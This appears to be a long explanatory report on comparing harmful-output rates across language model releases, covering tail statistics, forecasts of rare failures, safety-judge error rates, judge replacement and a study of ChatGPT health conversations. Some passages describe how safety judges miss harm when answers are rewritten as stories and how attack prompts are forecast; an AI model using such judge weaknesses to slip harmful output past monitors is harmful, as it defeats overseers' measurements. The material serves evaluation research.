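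The last two columns of the table also show that tail averages, like other means, depend on the unit of the scores. Both columns use the same worst responses, but the gaps between models look much larger in log-risk. The unit can even change the order of the models. In its worst 5 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a slightly lower log-risk than Qwen3-235B (3.868 against 3.895) but a slightly higher harm score (0.971 against 0.967). Tail averages therefore don't have the full benefit of using ranks.

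*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* compares tail averages across every possible slice, from the very worst responses to all of them, rather than at a single one. One model beats another by second-order stochastic dominance if its tail average is at least as good for every slice. Neither version in the 1,000-response example dominates the other.

The paper shows how a ranking that ignores the tail can mislead. On a test of how well twelve models follow instructions, Flan-T5 ranked sixth by mean win rate, a common measure of how often one model's results beat another's. It ranked close to last by the methods that account for the whole distribution. Mean win rate, like Ho's statistic for school tests, ignores the size of each win.

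In the paper's toxicity test, five models each completed about 20,000 sentence openings ten times, and software scored the completions for insults, threats and other abuse. First-order and second-order comparisons ranked the models identically on the combined set of openings. Scoring the openings along with the completions did change the ranking, moving Falcon 40B from fourth to second.

To combine several measures, the paper replaces each score with its rank among the responses of all the models in the comparison. This allows measures with different units to be combined, but a model's result then depends on which other models are included. To compare a series of releases, the developer would have to keep the same pool of reference responses, as with an anchored-quantile threshold.

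### Forecasting the rarest failures

A test with 1,000 requests can't directly measure a failure that occurs on one request in a million, but a popular chatbot may receive millions of requests a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate such failures from the upper quantiles of a small test.

The method starts with the probability that a particular request draws a harmful answer. A model may refuse a request on most tries and still answer it once in a thousand. Measuring this probability for many requests shows how close the model is to failing, even if every answer in the test was safe. The next step is to look at the most dangerous 1 percent of requests, the most dangerous 0.1 percent and so on, and extend the pattern to rarer ones.

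Their method assumes that −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by the same factor each time *n* grows tenfold, where *Q*(*n*) is the probability exceeded by only one request in *n*. They fit this pattern to the ten requests with the highest probabilities. A simplified example with two invented model versions uses only two measured quantiles for each.

| Request's place in the ranking | Version A, chance of a harmful answer | Version B, chance of a harmful answer |
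|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1% | 0.8% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 13% | 5.4% |

For version A, −ln *Q* falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more reductions of a third bring it to about 2.0, a probability of 13 percent. Version A looks safer at the 99th percentile but is forecast to be more than twice as dangerous for the rarest requests. If the forecast is correct, a tester who compared only the 99th percentiles would choose the wrong version.

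Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. It was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that assumes a bell-shaped distribution. For most of these tests, they measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the chance of any useful instructions.

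They also found that total risk can be high even when no single request is very dangerous, because small chances add up over many requests just as they do over many tries of one request. A developer who looked only at the most dangerous request would miss this risk.

The forecasts assume that people will send the same kinds of requests after release as in the test. Attackers who adapt to a new version would break that assumption. The forecasts also depend heavily on which requests happen to be in the test, because only the top ten requests determine the result.

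Jones and colleagues used such forecasts to predict which of two request-writing models would produce the single most effective attack on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always giving the more common answer. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time. The experiment compared sources of attacks, not versions of a chatbot, but it suggests that these forecasts can detect very large differences in the tail more reliably than a doubling.

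## Whether the judge measures every version alike

All three ways of comparing versions rely on the judge, but each has a different requirement. Comparing against a reference model works if the judge's mistakes affect both models equally and so cancel out. A fixed threshold works if the judge would give the same answer the same score next year. Comparing quantiles requires only that the judge ranks answers correctly, both within each version and across versions.

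Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the two rates to estimate quantities that make sense to compare. The earlier pair, with one rate based on one try and the other on 392, does not meet this condition. The second, measurement validity, means that each measured rate is a sound estimate of its quantity. A comparison lacks measurement validity if the judge makes more mistakes on one version than on another, even when the testers count everything in the same way.

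### How the judge's mistakes change a rate

Call the true share of harmful answers *a*. The judge flags a share of the harmful answers, the true positive rate (TPR), and by mistake also flags a share of the harmless ones, the false positive rate (FPR). On average, the tester will see

measured rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally unsafe systems can get different scores even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Both systems give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80 percent of each system's answers, but the measured rate is 46 percent for one system and 60 percent for the other. These figures fit a judge that catches 76 percent of the first system's harmful answers and 90 percent of the second's, and wrongly flags 16 percent of the first system's harmless answers and 30 percent of the second's.

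Chouldechova and colleagues also cite real cases. One team found that two different judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of behaving safely for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Another team found that measured rates fell as models wrote longer answers, perhaps because the judge's error rates depend on length. New versions often differ from old ones in how long their answers are and how they word refusals, so similar problems could easily affect a comparison of releases.

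### A real improvement that looks like a decline

Few answers are harmful in ordinary use, so false alarms can make up most of what the judge flags. Suppose the judge catches 90 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones, and that a new version halves the true rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The table shows what the tester would measure in this case and in two others where the judge's error rates differ for the new version.

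| Case | True rate | TPR | FPR | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 1% | 0.90 | 0.02 | 2.88% |
| New version, same error rates | 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.02 | 2.44% |
| New version, more false alarms | 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.03 | 3.4% |
| New version no safer, more missed harm | 1% | 0.45 | 0.02 | 2.43% |

If the judge has the same error rates for both versions, the measured rate correctly falls. The absolute change is also nearly right, at 0.44 percentage points instead of 0.5. In general, the measured absolute change is the true one multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is 0.88 here. But the relative change is far too small. Both rates include about 20 false alarms per thousand answers, which cancel when the tester subtracts one rate from the other but not when the tester divides them, so the halving looks like a fall of 15 percent.

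If the new version's style raises the false positive rate to 3 percent, the measured rate rises to 3.4 percent, and a version that does half as much harm appears to do more. Even a rise from 2 to 2.44 percent in the false positive rate would hide the whole improvement. The last row shows the opposite error. The new version is as harmful as the old one, but the judge misses more than half of its harmful answers, perhaps because they sound more careful. The measured rate is almost the same as after a real halving, and the tester could not tell from the judge's verdicts which had happened.

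Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a judge with constant error rates makes low rates look too high and high rates look too low. With the judge's error rates on the old version, given in the table, false alarms and missed harm cancel out at a true rate of about 17 percent. False alarms therefore matter most for estimates of ordinary use, while missed harm matters more on a set of deliberately difficult requests, where a large share of answers may be harmful.

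### Whether style changes the error rates

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested whether style alone can change a judge's error rates. They took 100 answers from a public test set, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news and as stories. People who labelled the rewritten answers agreed with the original labels at least 99 percent of the time, so the amount of harm had hardly changed. Eiras and colleagues then ran four widely used safety judges on both sets. Their error rates imply these counts for the stories:

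| Judge | Original answers flagged | Same answers as stories, flagged | Truly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 55 | 39 | 50 |
| ShieldGemma | 30 | 17 | 50 |
| WildGuard | 55 | 47 | 50 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54 | 58 | 50 |

If a new version differed from the old one only in answering with stories, a developer using HarmBench's judge would report a 16-point fall in the harmful output rate, while an outside tester using Llama Guard 3 would report a four-point rise. Bullet points made less difference, changing each judge's count by four at most. Successive releases probably differ less in style than a plain answer does from a story, but when harm is rare, a much smaller effect can reverse a comparison. The test had 50 harmless answers, so one extra false alarm raises the false positive rate by two points, and the experiment could not detect a shift from 2 to 3 percent like the one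 in the table of cases above.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives broader evidence that the accuracy of safety judges depends heavily on which model wrote the answer. The study used human labels for 6,642 answers that four models gave under attack. One judge had already flagged all of these answers as harmful, so the study is informative about false alarms but not about how much harm judges miss.

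A quantile comparison has the same problem. Suppose a judge adds half a grade to every answer in the new version's style. The new version's answers stay in the right order among themselves, but each ranks above old answers that are slightly more harmful. More of the new answers then exceed an anchored-quantile threshold, just as more would exceed a fixed one.

### Correcting the measured rate

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

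*a* = (measured rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language models as judges, as does *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). In the rare-harm example, it changes the old version's 2.88 percent to (2.88 − 2) ÷ 0.88 = 1 percent. For the new version with more false alarms, the tester has to use the higher false positive rate, which gives (3.435 − 3) ÷ 0.87 = 0.5 percent. Using the old version's error rates instead would give 1.6 percent, so the tester would report a 63 percent rise when the true rate had halved. Without correction, the tester would report a rise of only 19 percent.

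To estimate the judge's error rates, the tester must have people label a sample of answers and then compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. Lee and colleagues show that one labelled sample can be used for test sets with different shares of harmful answers, provided the judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is truly harmful. A developer could then label answers once and reuse the result for every release. But the condition fails if the judge's verdicts also depend on style, as they did for all four judges in the experiment by Eiras and colleagues.

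Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the error that can arise when two models share one correction. The study tested whether models answered exam questions correctly, not whether they did harm, but the arithmetic is the same. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but Mistral Large, acting as judge, put it 12.7 points behind. A correction shared by both models made the estimate worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a confidence interval far from zero. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (TPR − FPR was 0.09) but did better on Qwen's (0.38).

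Correcting each model separately removed the false certainty but left an interval from about −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. Fiedler got the best results from another method, PPI++. It starts with the rate in the human-labelled sample, then adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on the whole test and its rate on that sample. The fraction is small when the judge is poor, so the estimate rests mostly on the human labels. On biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

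In mathematics the two models were practically equal, and the judge was better and its performance did not differ significantly between them. The uncorrected comparison still put Gemma behind by 4.6 points, and the shared correction widened the gap to 8.9 points. Fiedler concludes that testers should report TPR − FPR for each model, with its uncertainty, and weaken their claims when the judge is poor or the two values differ. The mathematics result suggests caution even when the two values look similar, especially if the versions are nearly equal.

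### When the false positive rate is near the measured rate

The correction subtracts the false positive rate from the measured rate. If the two are close, a small error in the false positive rate becomes a large error in the result. Suppose people label 1,000 harmless answers and the judge flags 20 of them. The false positive rate is 2 percent, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.3 to 3.1 percent. If the measured rate is 2.44 percent, the true rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 1.3 percent. The tester couldn't say whether the new version was better than the old one, whose rate was 1 percent.

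Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected rate shows how many labels the tester would need:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *a*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] ÷ (TPR − FPR)².

Here *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of answers the judge scored, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of answers that people labelled harmless and harmful. When *a* is small, the last term in the square brackets almost disappears. When *n* is large, the first term is small too, so the remaining uncertainty comes mainly from the false positive rate.

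To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent, testers would need people to label about 16,000 harmless answers from each version, even if the judge scored an unlimited number. Without the judge, people would need to label only about 4,700 randomly chosen answers from each version. The correction is therefore a poor use of human time when harmful answers are rarer than the judge's false positives. It is more useful on difficult test sets, where harmful answers are common and the false positive rate matters less.

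The correction sometimes gives no usable answer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, uses it to estimate how often different reviewers made similar points. Its classifier had wrongly flagged 3 of 94 labelled pairs, a false positive rate of 3.2 percent. If the measured rate was below 3.2 percent, the formula gave a negative number, which the authors replaced with zero. That zero doesn't show that the true rate is zero. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because it is based on only three mistakes, and could plausibly be anywhere between 1 and 9 percent.

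A measured rate of zero can be just as uninformative if the judge misses most of the harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge for AI agents that handle transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the types of fault that people had found, and in one set of conversations it flagged nothing. The authors argue that such a zero can't set an upper limit on the true rate unless people also check the conversations, because the agent may have behaved well or the judge may have missed its faults. If a judge catches a fifth of faults and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 10 percent would mean a true rate of 50 percent. The authors offer such figures only as a rough illustration, because they measured the judge's performance on types of fault rather than on single responses.

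### When the judge changes

A judge can also change between two tests. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. It scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning how likely the text is to be rude or abusive. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and retrained it from time to time. Many researchers used it to score the output of language models, usually counting text above 0.5 as toxic.

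Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) checked the effect of this retraining in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023 they rescored a well-known set of about 99,000 sentence openings that its creators had scored before September 2020. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and only 232 openings moved from harmless to toxic. The whole change came from the judge, because the text was identical. Pozzobon and colleagues put the drop at 49 percent, although these counts give 46 percent.

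The change also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a public benchmark, had scored 37 models with Perspective as it added them, and kept those scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the stored answers in April 2023, the share of toxic answers changed for 13 models and the ranks of 24 changed. One older OpenAI model went from 10.7 to 9.0 percent toxic answers and from 35th place to 23rd. Rescoring usually lowered the toxicity of older results, so under the original scores a newer model could look safer than an older one only because a more lenient version of Perspective had scored it.

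Combining old and new scores caused a further error. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and harmless openings, and many sorted the openings by their published scores but scored the models' continuations afresh. The "toxic" group then contained thousands of openings that the newer judge scored as harmless. Models looked less toxic on this group than when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything. They advise researchers to rescore all the text they use, including the openings.

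Users couldn't have tracked these changes reliably. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. They report that Jigsaw retrained the model without keeping old versions available or publishing a list of changes, and that it announced updates only in a group, which it said couldn't cover them all. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, less than a hundred words of English. Its documentation didn't mention this limit. If an old version of a chatbot gave short answers and a new one gave long answers with the harmful part near the end, Perspective would have missed more of the new version's harm.

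According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool. After that, nobody will be able to score a new model with Perspective or rerun it to check an old score. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can run another judge on the same text to see how its scores relate to Perspective's, but they still won't know how Perspective would have scored a model released in 2027.

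A developer that uses a fixed threshold can have the same problem if its judge is private. Google at least warns readers in its model cards that its tests have changed.

### Replacing a judge with its successor

Many testers now use general language models as judges and replace them when a newer version comes out. If newer judges were always stricter by the same amount, testers could correct for it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether this was true of three families of open-weight models. The judges scored proposals for machine learning research, not harmful outputs. Zhang and Yang gave the old and new judge in each family the same proposals and instructions, and fixed their main analyses before they saw the scores.

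They also measured how many of the proposals in the old judge's top 30 percent were not in the new judge's. Some turnover would occur even with the same judge, because it can score the same proposal differently the second time. The last column gives the turnover beyond that amount.

| Judge replaced | Average change in scores | Turnover in the top 30% | Turnover beyond ordinary variation |
|---|---|---|---|
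| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | more lenient by 0.33 standard deviations | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | stricter by 0.11, possibly by chance | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | more lenient by 0.45 | 59% | 14 points |

A newer judge is not always stricter, since some of these judges became stricter and others more lenient. In Guo's study of peer review, by contrast, the newer Claude and Gemini judges both accepted fewer papers. A tester therefore has to measure whether the newer judge is stricter or more lenient for each pair of judges.

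About 45 points of Mistral's 59 percent turnover are ordinary variation between two runs of the same version. The greater problem is that the new Mistral judge gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so a tester who checked only the comments would have noticed nothing wrong. Rewording the instructions restored some of the variation in its scores. The same judge could also still tell good work from bad on a separate set of code reviews, so the failure was specific to one task and one set of instructions.

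Zhang and Yang also tried to convert old scores into new ones with a straight-line formula, like the one that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius. For Qwen, a formula fitted to enough proposals could correct most of the shift in the average. But for both Qwen and Gemma, the formula explained less than 8 percent of the variation in the changes to individual proposals' scores. The new Gemma judge was much stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Two proposals with the same old score could therefore get different new scores, and no formula that uses only the old score can predict both.

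Rescaling a judge's scores also can't change its ranking, as long as higher scores stay higher. If the old judge put proposal A above proposal B and the new one puts B above A, rescaling the new judge's scores leaves B on top. This is a problem for quantile comparisons but matters less for a fixed threshold, where the tester only needs to put answers on the correct side of one line. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4 as judge, the two put 33 percent of proposals on different sides of a cut-off, and recalibration reduced this to 19 percent.

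The percentages may not carry over to harmful outputs, since the judges behaved differently even on code reviews, but a safety judge could fail in the same ways. For example, a new judge might be stricter than the old one about swearing and more lenient about polite but dangerous medical advice. The measured rate could then stay the same even though the judge was counting different answers as harmful.

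Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judgments before anyone adopts a new judge. Testers should reject the judge if it gives most items the same score or can no longer separate good items from bad. If the ranking has changed by more than it does between two runs of the same judge, they should rescore everything with the new judge or keep the old one. If only the general level of the scores has moved, recalibration is enough. Zhang and Yang chose the cut-offs after seeing much of their data, so the cut-offs need further testing. Still, a safety team could run a similar check on a few dozen answers whose severity people have agreed on.

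### What would settle a comparison

A tester can separate a change in the model from a change in the judge by storing every answer, along with the request and whatever else the judge saw. When the judge changes, the tester runs the new one on the old answers too. Suppose a developer still has access to both judges and gets these measured rates:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old version's answers | 4.0% | 2.5% |
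| New version's answers | 3.5% | 3.0% |

If the developer had scored each version only with the judge in use at the time, the rate would have appeared to fall from 4.0 to 3.0 percent. Rescoring the old answers shows that the new judge flags fewer of them as harmful. The rate rose from 2.5 to 3.0 percent under the new judge but fell from 4.0 to 3.5 percent under the old one, so the developer needs people to label answers from both versions. If both judges had shown a change in the same direction, the developer could be more confident in that direction, though two judges can share a mistake.

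When harm is rare, people can label fewer answers by concentrating on those the judge flagged. In the rare-harm example with constant error rates, the judge would flag about 288 of 10,000 answers from the old version and 244 of 10,000 from the new one. People reading all 532 would find about 90 harmful answers from the old version and 45 from the new one, a difference too large to be chance. If the new version's style had raised the false positive rate to 3 percent, they would read about 100 more answers but still find 45 harmful ones from that version.

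They would also need to look for harm that the judge missed. Suppose they read 1,000 of the new version's unflagged answers, chosen at random, and find nothing harmful. Then probably no more than 0.3 percent of the unflagged answers, or about 29, are harmful. With the 45 already found, the new version would have at most about 74 harmful answers in 10,000, compared with at least 90 for the old one. Chance variation in the counts of 45 and 90 makes the margin less certain, and a careful tester would read more unflagged answers. Even so, reading about 1,500 answers would give better evidence than the judge's verdicts on 20,000.

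Human readers also make mistakes. If a reader wrongly marks 1 percent of harmless answers as harmful, a random sample from a version with a true harmful rate of 1 percent will produce about as many false alarms as real cases of harm. At least two people should therefore read each answer that the judge or a first reader marks as harmful, without knowing which version produced it.

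## Whether the versions answered the same requests

Two versions' harmful output rates aren't comparable if users asked them different things, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Testers can avoid this by sending both versions the same requests, but then they learn little about what happens when people choose their own. Studies of real use show what people received, but researchers then have to work out how much of any change came from the model.

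### The ChatGPT health study

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared successive versions of ChatGPT using the donated health conversations described earlier. They recruited participants through Clickworker, a website for small paid jobs, between December 2025 and February 2026. A program on each participant's device removed names and contact details before the upload. Of the 1,252 participants, 754 had at least one conversation about health. The histories go back to December 2022, so they cover every main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2.

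The researchers used software to group the conversations by topic, and a language model to sort the messages in health-related groups by purpose, such as general information, symptoms or emotional wellbeing. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then rated each of ChatGPT's answers about health, with up to five earlier exchanges for context, on the likelihood of harm, the severity of the possible harm and the adequacy of the safeguards. It also gave each answer an overall safety score from 1 to 7, where lower is worse.

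Each conversation's score was that of its worst answer, and a score of 3 or below counted as high-risk. No second judge scored the answers. One author read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each, such as a drug dose without a warning. This check supports the judge's high-risk labels but couldn't reveal harm the judge had missed.

The comparison of versions uses only the 14,420 conversations in which a single model gave all the answers. The table shows the share of these that were high-risk.

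| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | Absolute change | New rate ÷ old rate | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | +18.0 points | 2.7 | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | +28.4 points | 5.6 | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | +25.8 points | 6.6 | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | +14.9 points | 1.7 | 23.7% |

GPT-4o and GPT-5 had almost the same rates, between those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1. GPT-5's ranged from 19.0 to 24.3 percent, depending on the country. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, had the highest rate in every country, at 30.1 to 40.6 percent. The paper notes that people who use a mini model are not a random sample, so the gap may partly reflect who they are and what they ask.

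The upward trend is statistically significant in all four countries, but the authors describe it as weak. Their measure of association, Cramér's V, runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and is between 0.10 and 0.20 here. V can be low even when the rate rises enough to matter a great deal to users. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1 had each handled half of a set of conversations, India's rise from 10.9 to 28.9 percent would give a V of only 0.23. Most conversations were low-risk with every version, so knowing the version doesn't help much in predicting whether a particular conversation was high-risk.

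### How the reference model changes the result

Brazil's rate rose the most in percentage points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1, while Nigeria's rose the most as a ratio because it started lower. Pakistan had the smallest rise by either measure but the highest rate with GPT-5.1, so someone deciding where users most needed protection from that model might choose Pakistan.

GPT-5.2 looks better or worse depending on the reference model. Its high-risk rate was 5 to 20 points lower than that of its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.1, in all four countries, but 1.5 to 23.5 points higher than that of GPT-3.5. Compared with GPT-5, its rate was lower in India and Nigeria, higher in Brazil and within five points in Pakistan. The authors write that GPT-5.2's rate fell back in India and Nigeria but not in Brazil or Pakistan, which fits a comparison with GPT-5 but not with GPT-5.1.

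The GPT-5.2 figures are also the least certain, because they are based on only 30 to 282 conversations per country. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and the histories from outside India end that month. The sample of 30 must be Nigeria's, since none of the other three rates corresponds to a whole number of conversations out of 30. Nigeria's 10 percent is therefore three conversations, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 26 percent. That interval is too narrow if several of the conversations came from the same person.

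### Other users and later dates

Newer versions mostly handled later conversations, sometimes with different people. The ordering of versions stayed the same after adjusting for country and the purpose of the conversation. Among 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about health, 19.0 percent of conversations with GPT-5 were high-risk, compared with 27.8 percent with GPT-5.1.

Following the same people is a better test than comparing everyone, but it doesn't entirely remove the effect of differences between users. Suppose 10 percent of one person's conversations are high-risk and 40 percent of another's are, whichever version they use. If the first person has 70 conversations with GPT-5 and the second has 30, their combined rate is 19 percent. If they have 40 and 60 conversations with GPT-5.1, the combined rate is 28 percent, although neither person's risk has changed. The two reported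 figures appear to combine conversations in this way, so heavier use by a few high-risk users could account for some of the rise.

Calculating each user's change and averaging the results would solve this. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) did so for a different question about the same participants. They compared each person's first three active months with their last three, typically 20 months apart, to see whether their use of ChatGPT changed. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose by an average of 13.7 percentage points. This estimate is rough because human readers agreed with only 35 percent of the software's "expressing" labels.

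Such a slow change in habits can't explain much of the rise among the 240 users. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November. A change of 13.7 points in 20 months amounts to about two points in three months. Even if each new expressive conversation was 30 points more likely to be high-risk than the one it replaced, the overall rate would rise by only 0.6 points, compared with the observed 8.8. Habits had almost three years to change between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1, so they could have affected that comparison much more.

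The mix of users could matter most in the smallest samples. In Nigeria, 27.7 percent of women's conversations about health were high-risk, compared with 10.0 percent of men's. If men had most of the 30 Nigerian conversations with GPT-5.2, that alone could produce a rate near 10 percent. The authors report adjusting the version comparison for country and purpose, but not for gender.

### More serious questions

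The purpose of a conversation predicted risk much better than the user's age or gender did. Between 40 and 48 percent of conversations about a particular condition and its treatment were high-risk, compared with 8 to 12 percent of those seeking general health information. A change in the mix of questions could therefore change the overall rate considerably. For example, if condition questions have a high-risk rate of 45 percent and general questions 10 percent, increasing the share of condition questions from 10 to 40 percent raises the overall rate from 13.5 to 24 percent.

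Adjusting for purpose removes this effect only if the categories are accurate and narrow enough. One of the authors labelled 100 messages by hand, and 82 of the labels matched the software's. The software's most common mistake was to put a more specific question under general information. A single category also covers questions of very different seriousness, since someone asking about symptoms may have a cold or be having a heart attack.

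The scoring instructions make seriousness particularly important. The judge is to start from an overall score of 2 or 3 if the possible harm from an answer is severe or catastrophic, even when harm is unlikely. Good safeguards can add one point. An answer about chest pain can therefore be high-risk while an equally careful answer about a cold is not. If people brought more serious problems to GPT-5.1 than to GPT-3.5, the rate would have risen even if the answers were no worse.

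Other evidence suggests that people did start to ask about more sensitive subjects. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) studied about 138,000 conversations donated by 300 people in the United States and four European countries. The share of conversations about health was 33 percent higher with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, and the share about mental health was 19 percent higher, while the share about programming was 52 percent lower. A shift from programming to health would raise the chatbot's overall harmful output rate. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella measured the rate among health conversations, and the shift wouldn't raise that rate unless the health questions also became riskier.

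### Fewer refusals

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer versions may refuse less often. This would be a change in the model itself rather than in who uses it or what they ask, but it could raise the rate of high-risk output without the answers getting worse. Suppose an old version declines half of all risky questions and a new one declines a tenth, and 20 percent of each version's answers are high-risk. The share of risky questions that get a high-risk answer then rises from 10 to 18 percent.

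The scoring instructions favour caution, because they give advice to consult a professional as an example of an answer with almost no likelihood of harm. A version that only told the warfarin user to ask a pharmacist would probably get a high safety score, while one that recommended paracetamol and gave a dose but did not ask about a head injury might get a 3.

The better answer depends partly on whether the user can reach a pharmacist. Someone far from any clinic may ignore the advice and take ibuprofen, or may get no treatment for something serious. The judge scored each answer's safety but not its helpfulness, so the study can't show whether fewer refusals left users better or worse off. Wu and colleagues' measure, which also counts omissions as harm, might rank the two answers differently.

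### Longer conversations

Under the worst-answer rule, a conversation with more answers is more likely to count as high-risk, just as a request is when it is tried more times. If each answer independently has a 5 percent chance of being high-risk, a conversation with three answers has a 14 percent chance of counting as high-risk, and one with eight answers has a 34 percent chance.

Longer conversations can also hide an improvement. If the new version reduces the risk per answer from 5 to 4 percent, but conversations grow from three answers to eight, the high-risk rate per conversation doubles from 14 to 28 percent. A developer who counted answers and a researcher who counted conversations would then disagree about whether the model had become safer.

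The authors list longer conversations among the possible reasons for the rise, but they report no adjustment for length. We can calculate how much longer the conversations would have to be to explain the whole rise. If every answer carries the same independent risk, the required increase is

*k* = ln(1 − new rate) ÷ ln(1 − old rate),

where *k* is the number of times as many scored answers each conversation would need. For GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, this gives 1.8 in Pakistan, 3.0 in India, 6.6 in Brazil and 7.7 in Nigeria. For the 240 users who moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, it gives 1.5.

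Conversations could easily have become 50% longer, so length might explain the rise among those 240 users, but it is much less likely to explain all of the rise in Brazil or Nigeria. The calculation assumes that risk is spread evenly across conversations. If some conversations are risky from the start and others almost never are, extra answers add less risk, and conversations would have to grow even more than calculated to explain the rise.

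Whether to adjust for length depends on why conversations became longer. If people got used to chatting for longer, the extra risk isn't due to the new version. But a model can also prolong a conversation itself, for instance by ending an answer about headaches with an offer to draw up a treatment plan. If the user accepts and the plan is dangerous, adjusting for length would remove some of the harm that the new version caused from the comparison.

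Karnam and colleagues found signs that ChatGPT had begun to steer conversations more. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of the model's suggestions rose from about 11 percent to almost 50 percent, with most of the increase after the release of GPT-4o. This share has the same weakness as the worst-answer rule, because a longer conversation gives the user more chances to follow a suggestion. They also found that conversations grew longer over time when people treated ChatGPT as a companion.

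The best solution is to publish both a rate per answer, which shows whether individual answers have become more dangerous, and a rate per conversation, which shows how often people encounter danger in a whole exchange. In a long conversation, the user's fifth question may be a response to the model's fourth answer, so two versions that started with the same request may no longer face the same situation. A tester could therefore also compare only the first answers, before the model has influenced the conversation.

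### Conversations with more than one model

Keeping only conversations with a single model makes it clear which version gave each answer. But it probably removes a larger share of long conversations, because they give ChatGPT more opportunities to switch models. It may also remove some of the most sensitive conversations.

According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company had been sending parts of conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The blogger Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, as saying that the switch is temporary and happens message by message. A conversation that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 because the user showed distress would involve two models and so be excluded from the study.

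The direction of any bias is hard to predict. Removing these conversations excludes some of the riskiest requests, which could make a version look safer. It also excludes answers from models that OpenAI chose for their care with such requests, which could make ChatGPT as a whole look more dangerous than it was. Only 7.3 percent of the health conversations fell outside the comparison of versions, so the effect on most of the rates is probably modest, though it could be larger for emotional conversations.

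### What the study can support

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella claim only that risk did not decline as ChatGPT was upgraded. They say they can't fully separate the model from the time when people used it, and they don't claim that any single release is unsafe by design. If the judge is accurate enough, the claim is well supported as a description of these users' conversations from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, because it covers the dangerous advice they received whether the cause was the model, the question or the length of the conversation.

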